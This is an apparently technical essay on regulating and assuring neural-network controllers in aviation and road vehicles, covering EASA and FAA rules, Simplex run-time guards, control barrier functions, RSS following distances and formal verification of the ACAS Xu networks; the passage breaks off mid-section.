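On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first draft rules on AI in aviation, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. They respond to the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and also amended the basic law on aviation safety. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the draft covers Levels 1 and 2 and leaves reinforcement learning for later. It therefore would not cover a drone flying without human oversight, or a controller trained by reinforcement learning like SkyDreamer's.

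In *Navigating the Runway*, an article from the aviation training publisher Halldale, EASA said it would also initially limit how critical an AI system's function may be. Under the draft, networks could not keep learning in service. Engineers would retrain them offline and introduce each new version through a documented process.

EASA also wants organisations to monitor each system in service by defining measurable indicators, detecting deviations and keeping records that investigators can follow. An airline might log how far each aircraft strays from the centreline and find after some weeks that the average offset is growing at one airport, perhaps because its markings have faded. This monitoring is valuable, but it has a different purpose from the monitor in a guard, which has to act before the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

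The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants tighter limits. It told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. Applied strictly, that would keep neural network controllers out of airliners. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, said in the same article that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or the lower half of Level 3 before 2035, and none for systems that humans can't override before 2050.

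A second proposal is meant to connect these general specifications to the existing rules for each part of aviation. EASA's terms of reference for the work list rules on aircrew, air traffic control, aerodromes and drone airspace, among others. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reported that the second proposal was due in 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described it as still to come on 10 September 2026. EASA had not yet answered the comments on the first proposal, although the comment period ended on 10 March, according to its consultation list.

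The law behind the proposals has also been changing. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending both the AI Act and the aviation law. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the EU Council gave final approval to simplified AI rules in June 2026.

### Flying with nobody there

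Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, published on 3 June 2026, extends the guidance to the controllers that the draft rules leave out. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit knowledge) and Level 3. EASA (2026) said these applications could allow operations in which the human is "either remotely present, or not present". EASA accepted comments on the proposal until 12 August.

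The paper divides Level 3 into Level 3A, where a person oversees the system from a distance and can step in when it raises an alert, and Level 3B, where no human takes part. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA would allow a watchful human to be replaced by an independent "operational oversight system", which is close to a guard.

A concept paper has no legal force by itself. EASA can still make the paper's ideas binding on one aircraft maker, long before they bind everyone else, by imposing extra requirements called special conditions on an individual project. In its 2023 roadmap, EASA said it was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects this way.

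### The FAA, the joint standard and the UN

The FAA set out its approach in a 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, whose weights stay fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The FAA favours starting with low-risk uses and relying on existing rules and industry standards where possible. The roadmap places no requirements on manufacturers. A company that wants to certify a neural network controller must agree with the FAA on what evidence is sufficient for each project. European and US requirements may still end up similar, since the FAA was a member of the group that helped write NPA 2025-07, along with Boeing, Thales and Amazon.

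A joint group from the engineering bodies SAE International and EUROCAE is working on a standard (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE) for developing and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning. In March 2024 EASA described the standard as still in progress and expected to draw on it when deciding how manufacturers could comply. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a late-2025 slide deck by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, still lists the group as a contributor to EASA's guidance. Like DO-178C, the standard is voluntary in itself, and it would matter most once regulators accepted it as a way to comply.

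Road vehicles already have some binding international rules. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It applied at first up to 60 kilometres per hour and later up to 130. The car must not cause a collision that its maker could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, and it must stop if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. Authorities test the car and audit the maker's safety process. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 driver assistance.

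These regulations deal mainly with how the car behaves, so they apply whether its software is hand-written or learned. They bind only the countries that apply them. The United States does not take part in the agreement behind them, and carmakers there certify their own vehicles. UN working groups have also written a broader text for automated driving, which relies on a documented safety case, an audit of the maker's safety management, tests, and reports from cars in service.

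| Document | What it covers | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Airborne software | Voluntary, but the FAA and EASA accept it as a way to comply |
| ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 | Car electronics, hazards without faults, AI in cars | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | AI in general, with amendments to aviation law | Binding, with obligations phased in |
| NPA 2025-07 | Aviation AI at Levels 1 and 2 | Proposed |
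| Proposed Issue 03 | Adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning | Draft guidance, not binding |
| FAA roadmap | The FAA's plans for AI in aviation | Not binding |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Development of aircraft systems that use machine learning | Voluntary industry standard |
| UN Regulation 157 | Level 3 lane keeping on motorways | Binding in countries that apply it |

### Whether a good process can stand in for a failure rate

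There is a good case for assuring the learning process. Aviation already trusts conventional software based on how it was developed, and meeting all 71 objectives of DO-178C doesn't produce a failure rate either. Many network failures also start with mistakes that an auditor can find. The training data may contain no wet taxiways at night, someone may have labelled the wrong line as the centreline, or the training set may include copies of the test images, which inflates the score. An audit can catch any of these before the aircraft moves, whereas a test drive would reveal the missing wet taxiways only if it took place on a wet night.

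The objection is that a sound process does not show how often the network will fail. Suppose the taxiing network processes ten images a second and makes no errors on a million test images, all collected and labelled perfectly. A million images is about 28 hours of taxiing. Even if every image counted as an independent test, the rule of three would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that errors happen less than about once in nine hours. The real evidence is weaker, because successive video frames are nearly identical. One wrong command rarely takes an aircraft off the taxiway, so the accident rate could be much lower than the error rate, but the test doesn't show how much lower.

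DO-178C has the same weakness as learning assurance, but engineers can also read a finished conventional program and argue that it is correct, and they have decades of experience with aircraft whose software went through this process. Learning assurance has almost no such record. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a method with no completed projects an even chance of producing a safe enough system in its first, if there is no other evidence.

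EASA seems to accept much of this. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the agency concedes that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system and aims to keep the uncertainty within bounds. Its plan to limit how critical the first AI systems may be fits that view. Learning assurance looks worthwhile for systems of moderate importance, but on present evidence it can't support a claim of at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

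### What credit a guard earns

DO-178C already lets developers lower a function's software level if a separate monitor protects against that function's dangerous failures. The level then only has to match the harm from losing the function, so a guard could be very valuable.

Suppose engineers decide that a wrong steering command on the taxiway could have hazardous effects, which puts the steering software at Level B, with 69 objectives. They add a guard that measures the aircraft's position independently and brakes if it drifts too far. If the guard works, a network error can at worst cause an unnecessary stop. If they classify that stop as a minor problem, the network drops to Level D, with 26 objectives. Level D doesn't require engineers to verify low-level requirements or measure structural coverage, the steps least suited to a neural network.

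The credit applies only if the guard's own software meets Level B and its designers show that the guard detects the relevant failures in all the required conditions. The failure that makes the network dangerous must not also disable the guard. A guard that used the same camera as the network would probably fail that last requirement, because glare could blind both.

EASA's concept papers include guards but don't set a fixed amount by which a guard reduces the assurance required of the network. One of the four parts of the framework in Issue 02, "AI safety risk mitigation", adds a layer of protection against the risk that remains when learning assurance and explanations of the network's behaviour are insufficient. One example is a conventional backup that takes over from the network.

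Under proposed Issue 03, a system that makes flying safer overall could have its required assurance level reduced by one step. EASA would not allow this for the most catastrophic failures, and a guard would not automatically qualify for it.

In its September 2026 paper, EASA suggested a similar principle for AI tools that aviation organisations use in their work, under which a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. A guard on a moving vehicle rarely has time for full verification and can only check whether the vehicle is still in a recoverable state. Even so, the UK's Military Aviation Authority saw no way yet to prescribe a solution to the risks of learned software without "architectural mitigation", meaning protection built into the design of the wider system. ASTM F3269, an industry standard for guards on aircraft, describes one such design.

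The taxiing example is easy because the aircraft can stop. In flight, the guard instead needs a recovery function that can keep the aircraft flying, and the makers have to certify that function too.

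## How a guard works: monitor, switch and recovery

Most guards follow the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex controller with a simpler, trusted one. Lui Sha described the architecture in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity".

### Sha's idea

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that they can't prove correct and a slow one that they can. They run the fast program first, but allow it only to rearrange the items, not to change, add or delete any. A short check then tests whether the list is in order. If the check fails, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

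Vehicles are harder to guard because often nobody can check whether a steering command is correct. Sha's guard instead checks where the command would leave the vehicle. If the simple controller could still recover from there, the guard accepts the command, even if it looks odd. Otherwise, the guard rejects it.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an in-service example. Its normal flight-control software was new and complex, while its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been flying for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary one can handle. Neither controller is a neural network, but the same design could guard one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still proposes Simplex as the last layer of protection for vehicles that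 use large pretrained models.

### One cycle

For example, a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry. Its guard runs every 0.1 seconds, and the recovery function would brake at 4 m/s².

If the network proposes accelerating at 2 m/s², the monitor predicts that by the next check the car would be 2 metres closer to the lorry and travelling at 20.2 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 20.2²/(2 × 4), or about 51 metres. The monitor can therefore approve the command only if the lorry is now at least 53 metres away.

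The switch passes the network's command to the car if the lorry is 60 metres away, but sends the braking command if it is 52 metres away. At that moment the car could still stop within 50 metres, but after another 0.1 seconds of acceleration it could no longer stop in time.

The guard also needs a rule for returning control to the neural network. Some guards keep the recovery function in charge until the vehicle meets a separate release condition. Others return control as soon as the vehicle is back in a safe state, which can make the guard switch rapidly between the two controllers. Engineers call this chatter and can reduce it by requiring a larger safety margin to return control than to take it away.

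*Neural Simplex Architecture* (2020), by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, adapts the design to neural networks. Its guard can return control to the network, and the system retrains the network after an intervention so that it proposes fewer unsafe actions. The safety argument doesn't depend on successful retraining, because the guard checks the new network as it checked the old one. EASA's draft rules would still prohibit this kind of learning in service.

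### The parts under ASTM F3269-21

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) turns this design into components that an aircraft maker can present to a regulator. ASTM calls the approach run-time assurance, or RTA. Its committee wrote the standard mainly for drones, though it may also suit crewed aircraft.

| Part | Name in F3269-21 | In the car example |
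|---|---|---|
| Primary controller | Complex Function | The network that proposes accelerating |
| Sensor checks | Input Manager | Tests whether the distance and speed readings make sense |
| Monitor | Safety Monitor | Compares the predicted distance with the stopping distance |
| Switch | RTA Switch | Sends one of the two commands to the car |
| Recovery function | Recovery Function | Braking at 4 m/s² |

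In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the reasoning behind the standard, which they helped to revise. As with a monitor under DO-178C, every part except the Complex Function must meet the assurance level required for the network's task.

The standard also requires coverage, which means that every condition where the network may operate must have a monitor that can detect the network's misbehaviour and a recovery function that can deal with it. If either is missing, engineers must add it or prohibit the network from operating in that condition. For example, if the car's radar can detect a lorry only 80 metres ahead, the guard can protect the car only up to about 24.7 metres per second, by the same calculation as before. The network may not drive faster than that, even if it performs well at higher speeds.

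ASTM allows a person to act as the recovery function. This makes the monitor's task harder, because it has to account for human reaction time. A driver who needs two seconds to take over at 20 metres per second travels 40 metres before braking starts.

The standard lets developers improve the network after approval with little recertification, because the argument for the guard doesn't depend on knowing how the network behaves. This avoids much of the loss of test evidence at each update. But Hobbs, Mote and colleagues caution in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that a guard is meant to add confidence, and that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller.

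### The last moment to act

A guard has to act before the vehicle breaks a safety rule, while recovery is still possible. It must therefore distinguish allowed states, in which nothing has gone wrong yet, from recoverable states, in which the recovery function can still keep the vehicle within the allowed ones. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which is in an allowed state because it hasn't hit anything, but can no longer avoid the wall.

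For a car at distance d from a fixed obstacle, with speed v and braking b, the allowed states are those with d > 0. The recoverable states are those with

v²/(2b) < d, or equivalently v < √(2bd).

A car that brakes at 4 m/s² can stop within 50 metres only if it is travelling at 20 metres per second or less. Above that speed, a crash is already inevitable when the obstacle is 50 metres away.

Let R be the set of recoverable states and τ the time between checks. The guard may leave the network in control only if every state the vehicle could reach within τ is also in R. If the monitor has access to the network's command, it only has to check the states that command could produce; otherwise it has to check those that could result from any command the network might send.

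Suppose the vehicle starts in R. If the rule allows the network to continue, the vehicle will still be in R at the next check. If the rule doesn't allow it, the recovery function takes over while the vehicle is in R and recovery is still possible. The same reasoning applies at every check, so the vehicle never leaves R, whatever the network does. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car travels about 4 metres before it starts to slow, so the guard has to act about 4 metres earlier.

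Engineers can compute R in advance, which leaves little work for the onboard computer, but the computation becomes intractable for vehicles with many variables. The monitor can instead simulate the recovery manoeuvre at each check and test whether it ends somewhere the vehicle can stay safely. A car can end the manoeuvre by stopping, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so it might end by circling over clear ground. Simulation copes better with changing surroundings, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that the predictions may become less accurate the further ahead they reach.

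### Changing a command as little as possible

Instead of replacing the network's command, a guard can adjust it just enough to keep the vehicle safe. If the guard could only override the network by braking fully, the ride would be uncomfortable and the brakes would wear faster.

The designer chooses a function h of the vehicle's state that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. The guard then allows only commands that satisfy

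dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is how fast h is changing and α is a positive number. Far from danger h is large, so the vehicle may approach quickly. At the boundary h is zero, and the vehicle may come no closer. The condition implies h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), which never falls below zero, so a vehicle that starts safe stays safe.

Engineers call h a control barrier function. Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the guard picks the one closest to the network's command. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the standard form, which minimises the squared difference between the two commands.

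Suppose a drone is h metres from a virtual fence and α = 0.5 per second. The drone may approach the fence at no more than 0.5h metres per second, which is 5 metres per second at a distance of 10 metres. If the network commands 8 metres per second towards the fence and 6 along it at that distance, the guard reduces the 8 to 5 and leaves the 6 unchanged.

But a real drone can't change speed instantly. At 40 metres from the fence the limit is 20 m/s, and a drone flying at that limit would have to slow down at α × 20 = 10 m/s². If it can manage only 5 m/s², it can't satisfy the condition. Halving α solves this, but a drone flying at 20 m/s then has to start slowing down 80 metres from the fence instead of 40. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests for whether a permissible command will always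 exist, for vehicles whose motion follows linear equations.

Small adjustments can also stop the network from reaching its goal. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) notes that a filter can create resting points that the original controller didn't have. For example, if the network keeps steering a drone towards a target behind a wall, the guard may leave it hovering in front of the wall. The drone won't hit the wall, but it will stay there until its battery runs low, which is also dangerous.

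### A safe following distance

On a road, whether a state is recoverable also depends on what other drivers do. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, address this with a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). A car hemmed in by traffic can't guarantee that nobody will hit it, so RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident, given reasonable assumptions about everyone else.

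The rule for following another car assumes a bad case. The car in front brakes as hard as the rule supposes it can. The car behind accelerates throughout its response time, then brakes fairly gently until it stops. The minimum safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's acceleration during that time, and b_r and b_f are the two braking rates.

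Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerates at 2 m/s² in the meantime and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s². During the response time the rear car covers 10 + 0.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second. It needs another 21²/8 = 55.1 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The gap must therefore be 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres, which is roughly two seconds of driving.

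If the gap becomes too short, the car must make the proper response defined in RSS. It may accelerate at no more than 2 m/s² during the response time, and must then brake at 4 m/s² or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this won't hit the one in front, as long as the front car never brakes harder than assumed or drives backwards. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) sets out formal models and theorems for this rule and for the one governing cars that meet head-on.

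The gap depends heavily on the assumed braking rates and response time. If the front car might brake at 10 m/s², the gap grows from 40 to 45 metres. If it might stop instantly, the gap is 65 metres. With the original braking rates but a response time of one second, the gap is 56.5 metres. Larger gaps protect against more situations, but they make the car so cautious that it disrupts traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the values. An RSS monitor can guard any driving network because the rule doesn't depend on how the car chose its speed, but it needs accurate measurements of the gap and both cars' speeds.

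### How a guard changes the evidence needed

Suppose a network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and its guard misses one dangerous error in 1,000. If the two fail independently, accidents happen at a rate of

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000,

or once in 10 million hours. That is still 100 times the airliner limit for a single failure condition, but far better than the network alone.

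By the rule of three, showing a rate of one accident in 10 million hours takes 30 million hours of driving without an accident. Testing the parts separately takes only 30,000 hours for the network and 3,000 dangerous cases for the guard. A fleet of 100 cars could complete the network's hours in less than two weeks, and engineers could create the dangerous cases on a test track or in a simulator.

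Now suppose that 1 per cent of the network's errors have a cause that also blinds the guard, such as low sun in a camera they share. This is a common-cause failure. The guard misses all of these errors and one in 1,000 of the rest, so the share it misses is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.01099.

Accidents are now about eleven times as frequent as before, with about one every 910,000 hours. Engineers would do better to give the guard a different sensor, because other improvements hardly help. Even if the guard caught every error that has no shared cause, there would still be an accident every million hours.

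A shared cause of failure can also remove the time saved by testing the network and the guard separately. To show that the guard misses no more than one in 1,000 of the network's actual errors, engineers need about 3,000 of those errors. At one error per 10,000 hours, collecting them takes 30 million hours, as long as testing the complete system. Engineers can avoid the wait by creating test cases deliberately, but those cases include only the shared causes that somebody thought of. Testing the two parts separately therefore saves time only if engineers have other good reasons to believe that they fail independently.

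### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

The 1986 experiment that Butler and Finelli cited is still a useful test of the independence assumption. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities each to write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each of the 27 versions had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

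Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99 per cent of the time. But on 1,255 of the million tests, more than one program failed. That is about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

Some pairs were much worse than this average. Version 25 failed 97 times and version 8 failed 323 times, and they failed together on 94 tests, although they were written at different universities. If their failures had been independent, they would probably never have failed on the same test. If version 25 were a controller and version 8 its guard, the guard would be wrong on only 0.03 per cent of all tests but would miss 97 per cent of the controller's errors. By contrast, version 24 failed 260 times, but never on the same test as any of the nine programs from the other university.

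The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not on a computer with limited precision. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, others forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero.

Knight and Leveson caution that their result comes from one problem and may not apply to others. Supporters of multi-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described it incorrectly. Multi-version programming is attracting interest again because language models can write extra versions cheaply, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

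A Simplex guard should do better than a second version of the same program because it solves a different and easier problem. The car's guard only has to compare a measured distance with the stopping distance, not compute how to drive, which is a good reason to expect fewer shared programming mistakes. Solving a different problem doesn't help if the network and the guard rely on the same faulty distance reading. The experiment also shows that separate development alone is weak evidence of independence.

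### Proving the guard correct

A guard is usually simple enough for formal verification, which is rarely practical for a large camera network. NASA researchers Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to verify the Simplex design in general. They treat the primary controller as a black box. To apply their result to a particular drone, an engineer has to prove three statements:

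- The drone starts in a safe state, and either the monitor's condition for leaving the network in control holds or the drone is ready for a handover.
- While the network is in control, the drone stays safe, and whenever the monitor's condition fails, the drone is in a state from which the handover works.
- After a handover, the recovery function keeps the drone safe for as long as it runs.

If the guard can also return control, a fourth statement has to connect the condition for returning it with the condition for keeping it.

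In one of Slagel and colleagues' drone examples, two drones meet head-on and the recovery function moves one of them sideways. Suppose they must stay 8 metres apart, each flies at up to 15 metres per second, and the recovering drone can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s². Moving 8 metres sideways takes 2 seconds. If the monitor checks every 0.5 seconds, the manoeuvre might start half a second late, and in 2.5 seconds the drones could close by 75 metres. The guard therefore has to act while they are still 83 metres apart, and 15 of those metres are due to the checking interval.

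That proof covers the design, but the code on the drone could still contain a mistake. Engineers at NASA and elsewhere write monitors in a language called Copilot, which translates them into the programming language C. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents CopilotVerifier, a tool that tries to prove, for each monitor, that the C program raises exactly the same alarms as the original for every possible input.

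The tool found several bugs in the Copilot translator. In the C version, for example, the function that gives the sign of a number returned 1 for zero instead of 0. A monitor that relied on this function could have raised a false alarm or failed to raise a real one. NASA's Langley Research Center has since flown drones with monitors verified this way. The monitors warned of dangerous changes of flight mode, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal.

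CopilotVerifier can't check whether the engineers specified the right alarm. If a monitor's specification compared cosines, as four of Knight and Leveson's programs did, the C code would reproduce the mistake and still pass. By default, the tool checks only that the specification and the C code perform the same decimal arithmetic in the same order, and doesn't examine rounding errors. The proof also relies on the C compiler and on the code that responds to an alarm. Users write that code themselves, and in a guard it starts the recovery.

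### What the proofs assume

A proof about a guard applies to a model of the vehicle, so it may not hold for the real vehicle if the model is wrong about the sensors, motion or timing.

Slagel and colleagues assume that the monitor has the positions it needs at each check. In the head-on example, if each drone's reported position could be wrong by 3 metres, the guard would have to act 6 metres earlier. Engineers can allow for a known error, but if a sensor doesn't detect the other drone, the monitor can't react to it. Sensing problems are especially difficult for guards that rely on cameras. Zheng and colleagues note that errors in a neural network's perception carry over into the description of the scene that a monitor reads, so some researchers build monitors that check the camera network's output.

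The model of motion can also be wrong. Suppose the road to the lorry is wet and the car can brake at 3 m/s² instead of 4. If the guard starts braking 53 metres from the lorry, when the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, the car hits the lorry at about 9 metres per second. The proof is still correct, but it assumes the car can brake at 4 m/s². A guard for wet roads needs either a pessimistic braking figure, which makes it intervene earlier on dry roads, or a reliable way to measure grip.

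The proof requires the monitor to run at least as often as the design specifies. Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt or delay the guard. If the network shares a processor with the guard and uses all the computing time, the guard might calculate the right answer too late.

Engineers can also give a probabilistic guarantee of safety instead of an absolute one. In *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues (2021) model random disturbances, such as unpredictable changes in the speed of the car ahead, and prove that the vehicle stays safe with at least a stated probability. This is more realistic than assuming a perfect model, but the probability is only as accurate as the model of the disturbances.

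### Missed and false interventions

Because of these uncertainties, engineers have reason to make the guard act earlier. Suppose the distance sensor in the car example has random errors with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the guard acts at a measured distance of 53 metres, it will miss a car at the true limit half the time, because the car will appear to be further away. Acting at 56 metres reduces the chance of a miss to about one in 740. But the guard will also override the network more often when the network was about to brake anyway.

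This caution can waste much of the network's benefit. Zhong and colleagues report that early Simplex designs often used a needlessly small recoverable set, so the guard took control away from the better controller too soon. Later designs calculate the set more precisely, and some enlarge it by requiring the recovery function only to keep the vehicle safe, rather than also complete the journey.

False interventions also cause accidents, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. If the guard intervenes falsely once in 100 hours, and one in 100,000 false interventions causes an accident, they add one accident every 10 million hours. This equals the rate of accidents the guard fails to prevent when its failures are independent of the network's. A stricter setting that halved the missed interventions but doubled the false ones would then increase the total number of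 accidents.

With these figures, the guard intervenes needlessly about 100 times for every dangerous error it catches. Riders will mostly see the guard brake when there is no danger, and may reasonably want to turn it off.

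## ACAS Xu: collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft

Guards often intervene needlessly because their designers don't know in advance where the network will err. Designers can locate these errors in the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks by comparing each network's outputs with the table it approximates.

### From one table to 45 networks

Once a second, ACAS Xu chooses one of five advisories for avoiding another aircraft, called the intruder. It bases the choice on seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, the intruder's direction, its heading relative to the unmanned aircraft's, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five advisories are: "clear of conflict" (no turn), a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong turn to the left or right (3 degrees per second).

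Engineers computed the advice in advance by modelling an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next states with stated probabilities, and scoring every advisory in every state. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) reports that the raw output takes up hundreds of gigabytes. The horizontal table still exceeds 2 gigabytes after engineers thinned it by a factor of about 180, while a recent flight management computer from GE Aerospace has 512 megabytes of memory.

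In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) describe the 45 networks that could replace the table. Each network covers one of five possible previous advisories and one of nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost, and takes the other five facts as inputs. Each has six hidden layers of 50 units and about 13,000 parameters, and all 45 together need less than 3 megabytes.

These networks imitate an early prototype. The standardised ACAS Xu, which RTCA and EUROCAE published in December 2020 as DO-386 and ED-275, is larger and combines horizontal and vertical advice. Many studies use even simpler open-source versions called HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. In the current release of HorizontalCAS, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, while the standard covers speeds up to 600 knots, about five times as fast. Results for any of these research networks are weak evidence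 about an aircraft that meets the standard.

### One query, step by step

If an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network should not answer "clear of conflict". To check this by formal verification, engineers first have to turn it into exact ranges. In *Reluplex* they are:

- a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet;
- a direction within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead;
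- a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, where π would be exactly head-on;
- speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft and 960 for the intruder.

The network recommends the advisory with the lowest score, so the solver searches these ranges for an input that gives "clear of conflict" the lowest of the five scores. If it finds one, engineers can confirm the counterexample by running it through the network. If it proves that none exists, the property holds at every point in the ranges, which testing could not establish because there are infinitely many points.

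The search is hard because each of the network's 300 hidden units either passes its input on or outputs zero. If it were known which units did each, the network would reduce to linear equations and the search would be routine. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Reluplex avoids most of these cases by calculating bounds. If a unit receives 2a − b, where a lies between 0.6 and 1 and b between 0 and 1, the sum is between 0.2 and 2. The unit therefore always passes it on, and the solver doesn't need to check the other case. For the remaining units, Reluplex temporarily allows a mismatch between a unit's input and output and tries to repair it. It splits the query into two cases, one for each behaviour, only after five attempts on the same unit. After splits on about 10 per cent of the units, the bounds often determined the behaviour of all the others.

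The Reluplex team checked ten properties this way.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. No "clear of conflict" for an intruder approaching head-on | 42 | Proved | 8 hours |
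| 4. No "clear of conflict" for a slower intruder ahead, moving away | 42 | Proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. The right advisory throughout one region | 1 each | Proved | 5 to 50 hours each |
| 7. No strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer | – |
| 8. After "weak left" with large vertical separation, only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

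The counterexample to property 8 was a real disagreement between the network and the table, which engineers had also seen in simulations and planned to fix by retraining. The 35 failures of property 2 were acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory. In that case the fault was in the property, but a solver's output doesn't show whether the property or the network is at fault. *Reluplex* also acknowledges that its proofs were not fully guaranteed to be correct, because the solver used rounded arithmetic for speed.

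### What verifiers can handle now

Those running times are out of date. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that the contest still includes the ten ACAS Xu properties, as 186 separate queries, and that each tool now gets 116 seconds per query. The tool in second place, vibecheck, was built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

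The competition's networks range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. KE:SAI's camera-only driving policy has 68 million, about 5,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network but still within that range, so size is not the main obstacle to verifying a driving model. The 138-million-parameter network labels photographs, and each query checks only whether small changes to one photograph's pixels could change its label.

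Other image benchmarks also involve tiny changes. In one, the camera moves by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 20 metres per second covers in half a microsecond. Another uses image classifiers trained to withstand small changes. One labelled 84 per cent of its test images correctly, but the competition's winning tool could prove the correct label stable for only 66 per cent. Across six such classifiers, the tool left about 5 per cent of 60,000 queries undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

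For ACAS Xu, "an intruder straight ahead" can be written as a range for each of five input numbers. It would be useful to check that a driving model brakes whenever a pedestrian is in the way, but engineers can't pose that query because they have no comparable way to describe "a pedestrian in the way" in pixel values.

### Why correct answers don't prevent collisions

Property 3 holds on all 42 networks, but that doesn't show that the aircraft survives. At the speeds in the query, the two aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet apart they meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the aircraft about 22 feet sideways in that time. Whatever the network advises, two aircraft at the same height will pass within 500 feet of each other, which counts as a near mid-air collision.

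To show that the aircraft avoids collisions, engineers have to analyse the closed loop, meaning the network together with the aircraft's motion. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, did this for networks whose units apply a smooth S-shaped function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), instead of cutting off at zero. This function satisfies the differential equation

dσ/dx = σ(1 − σ),

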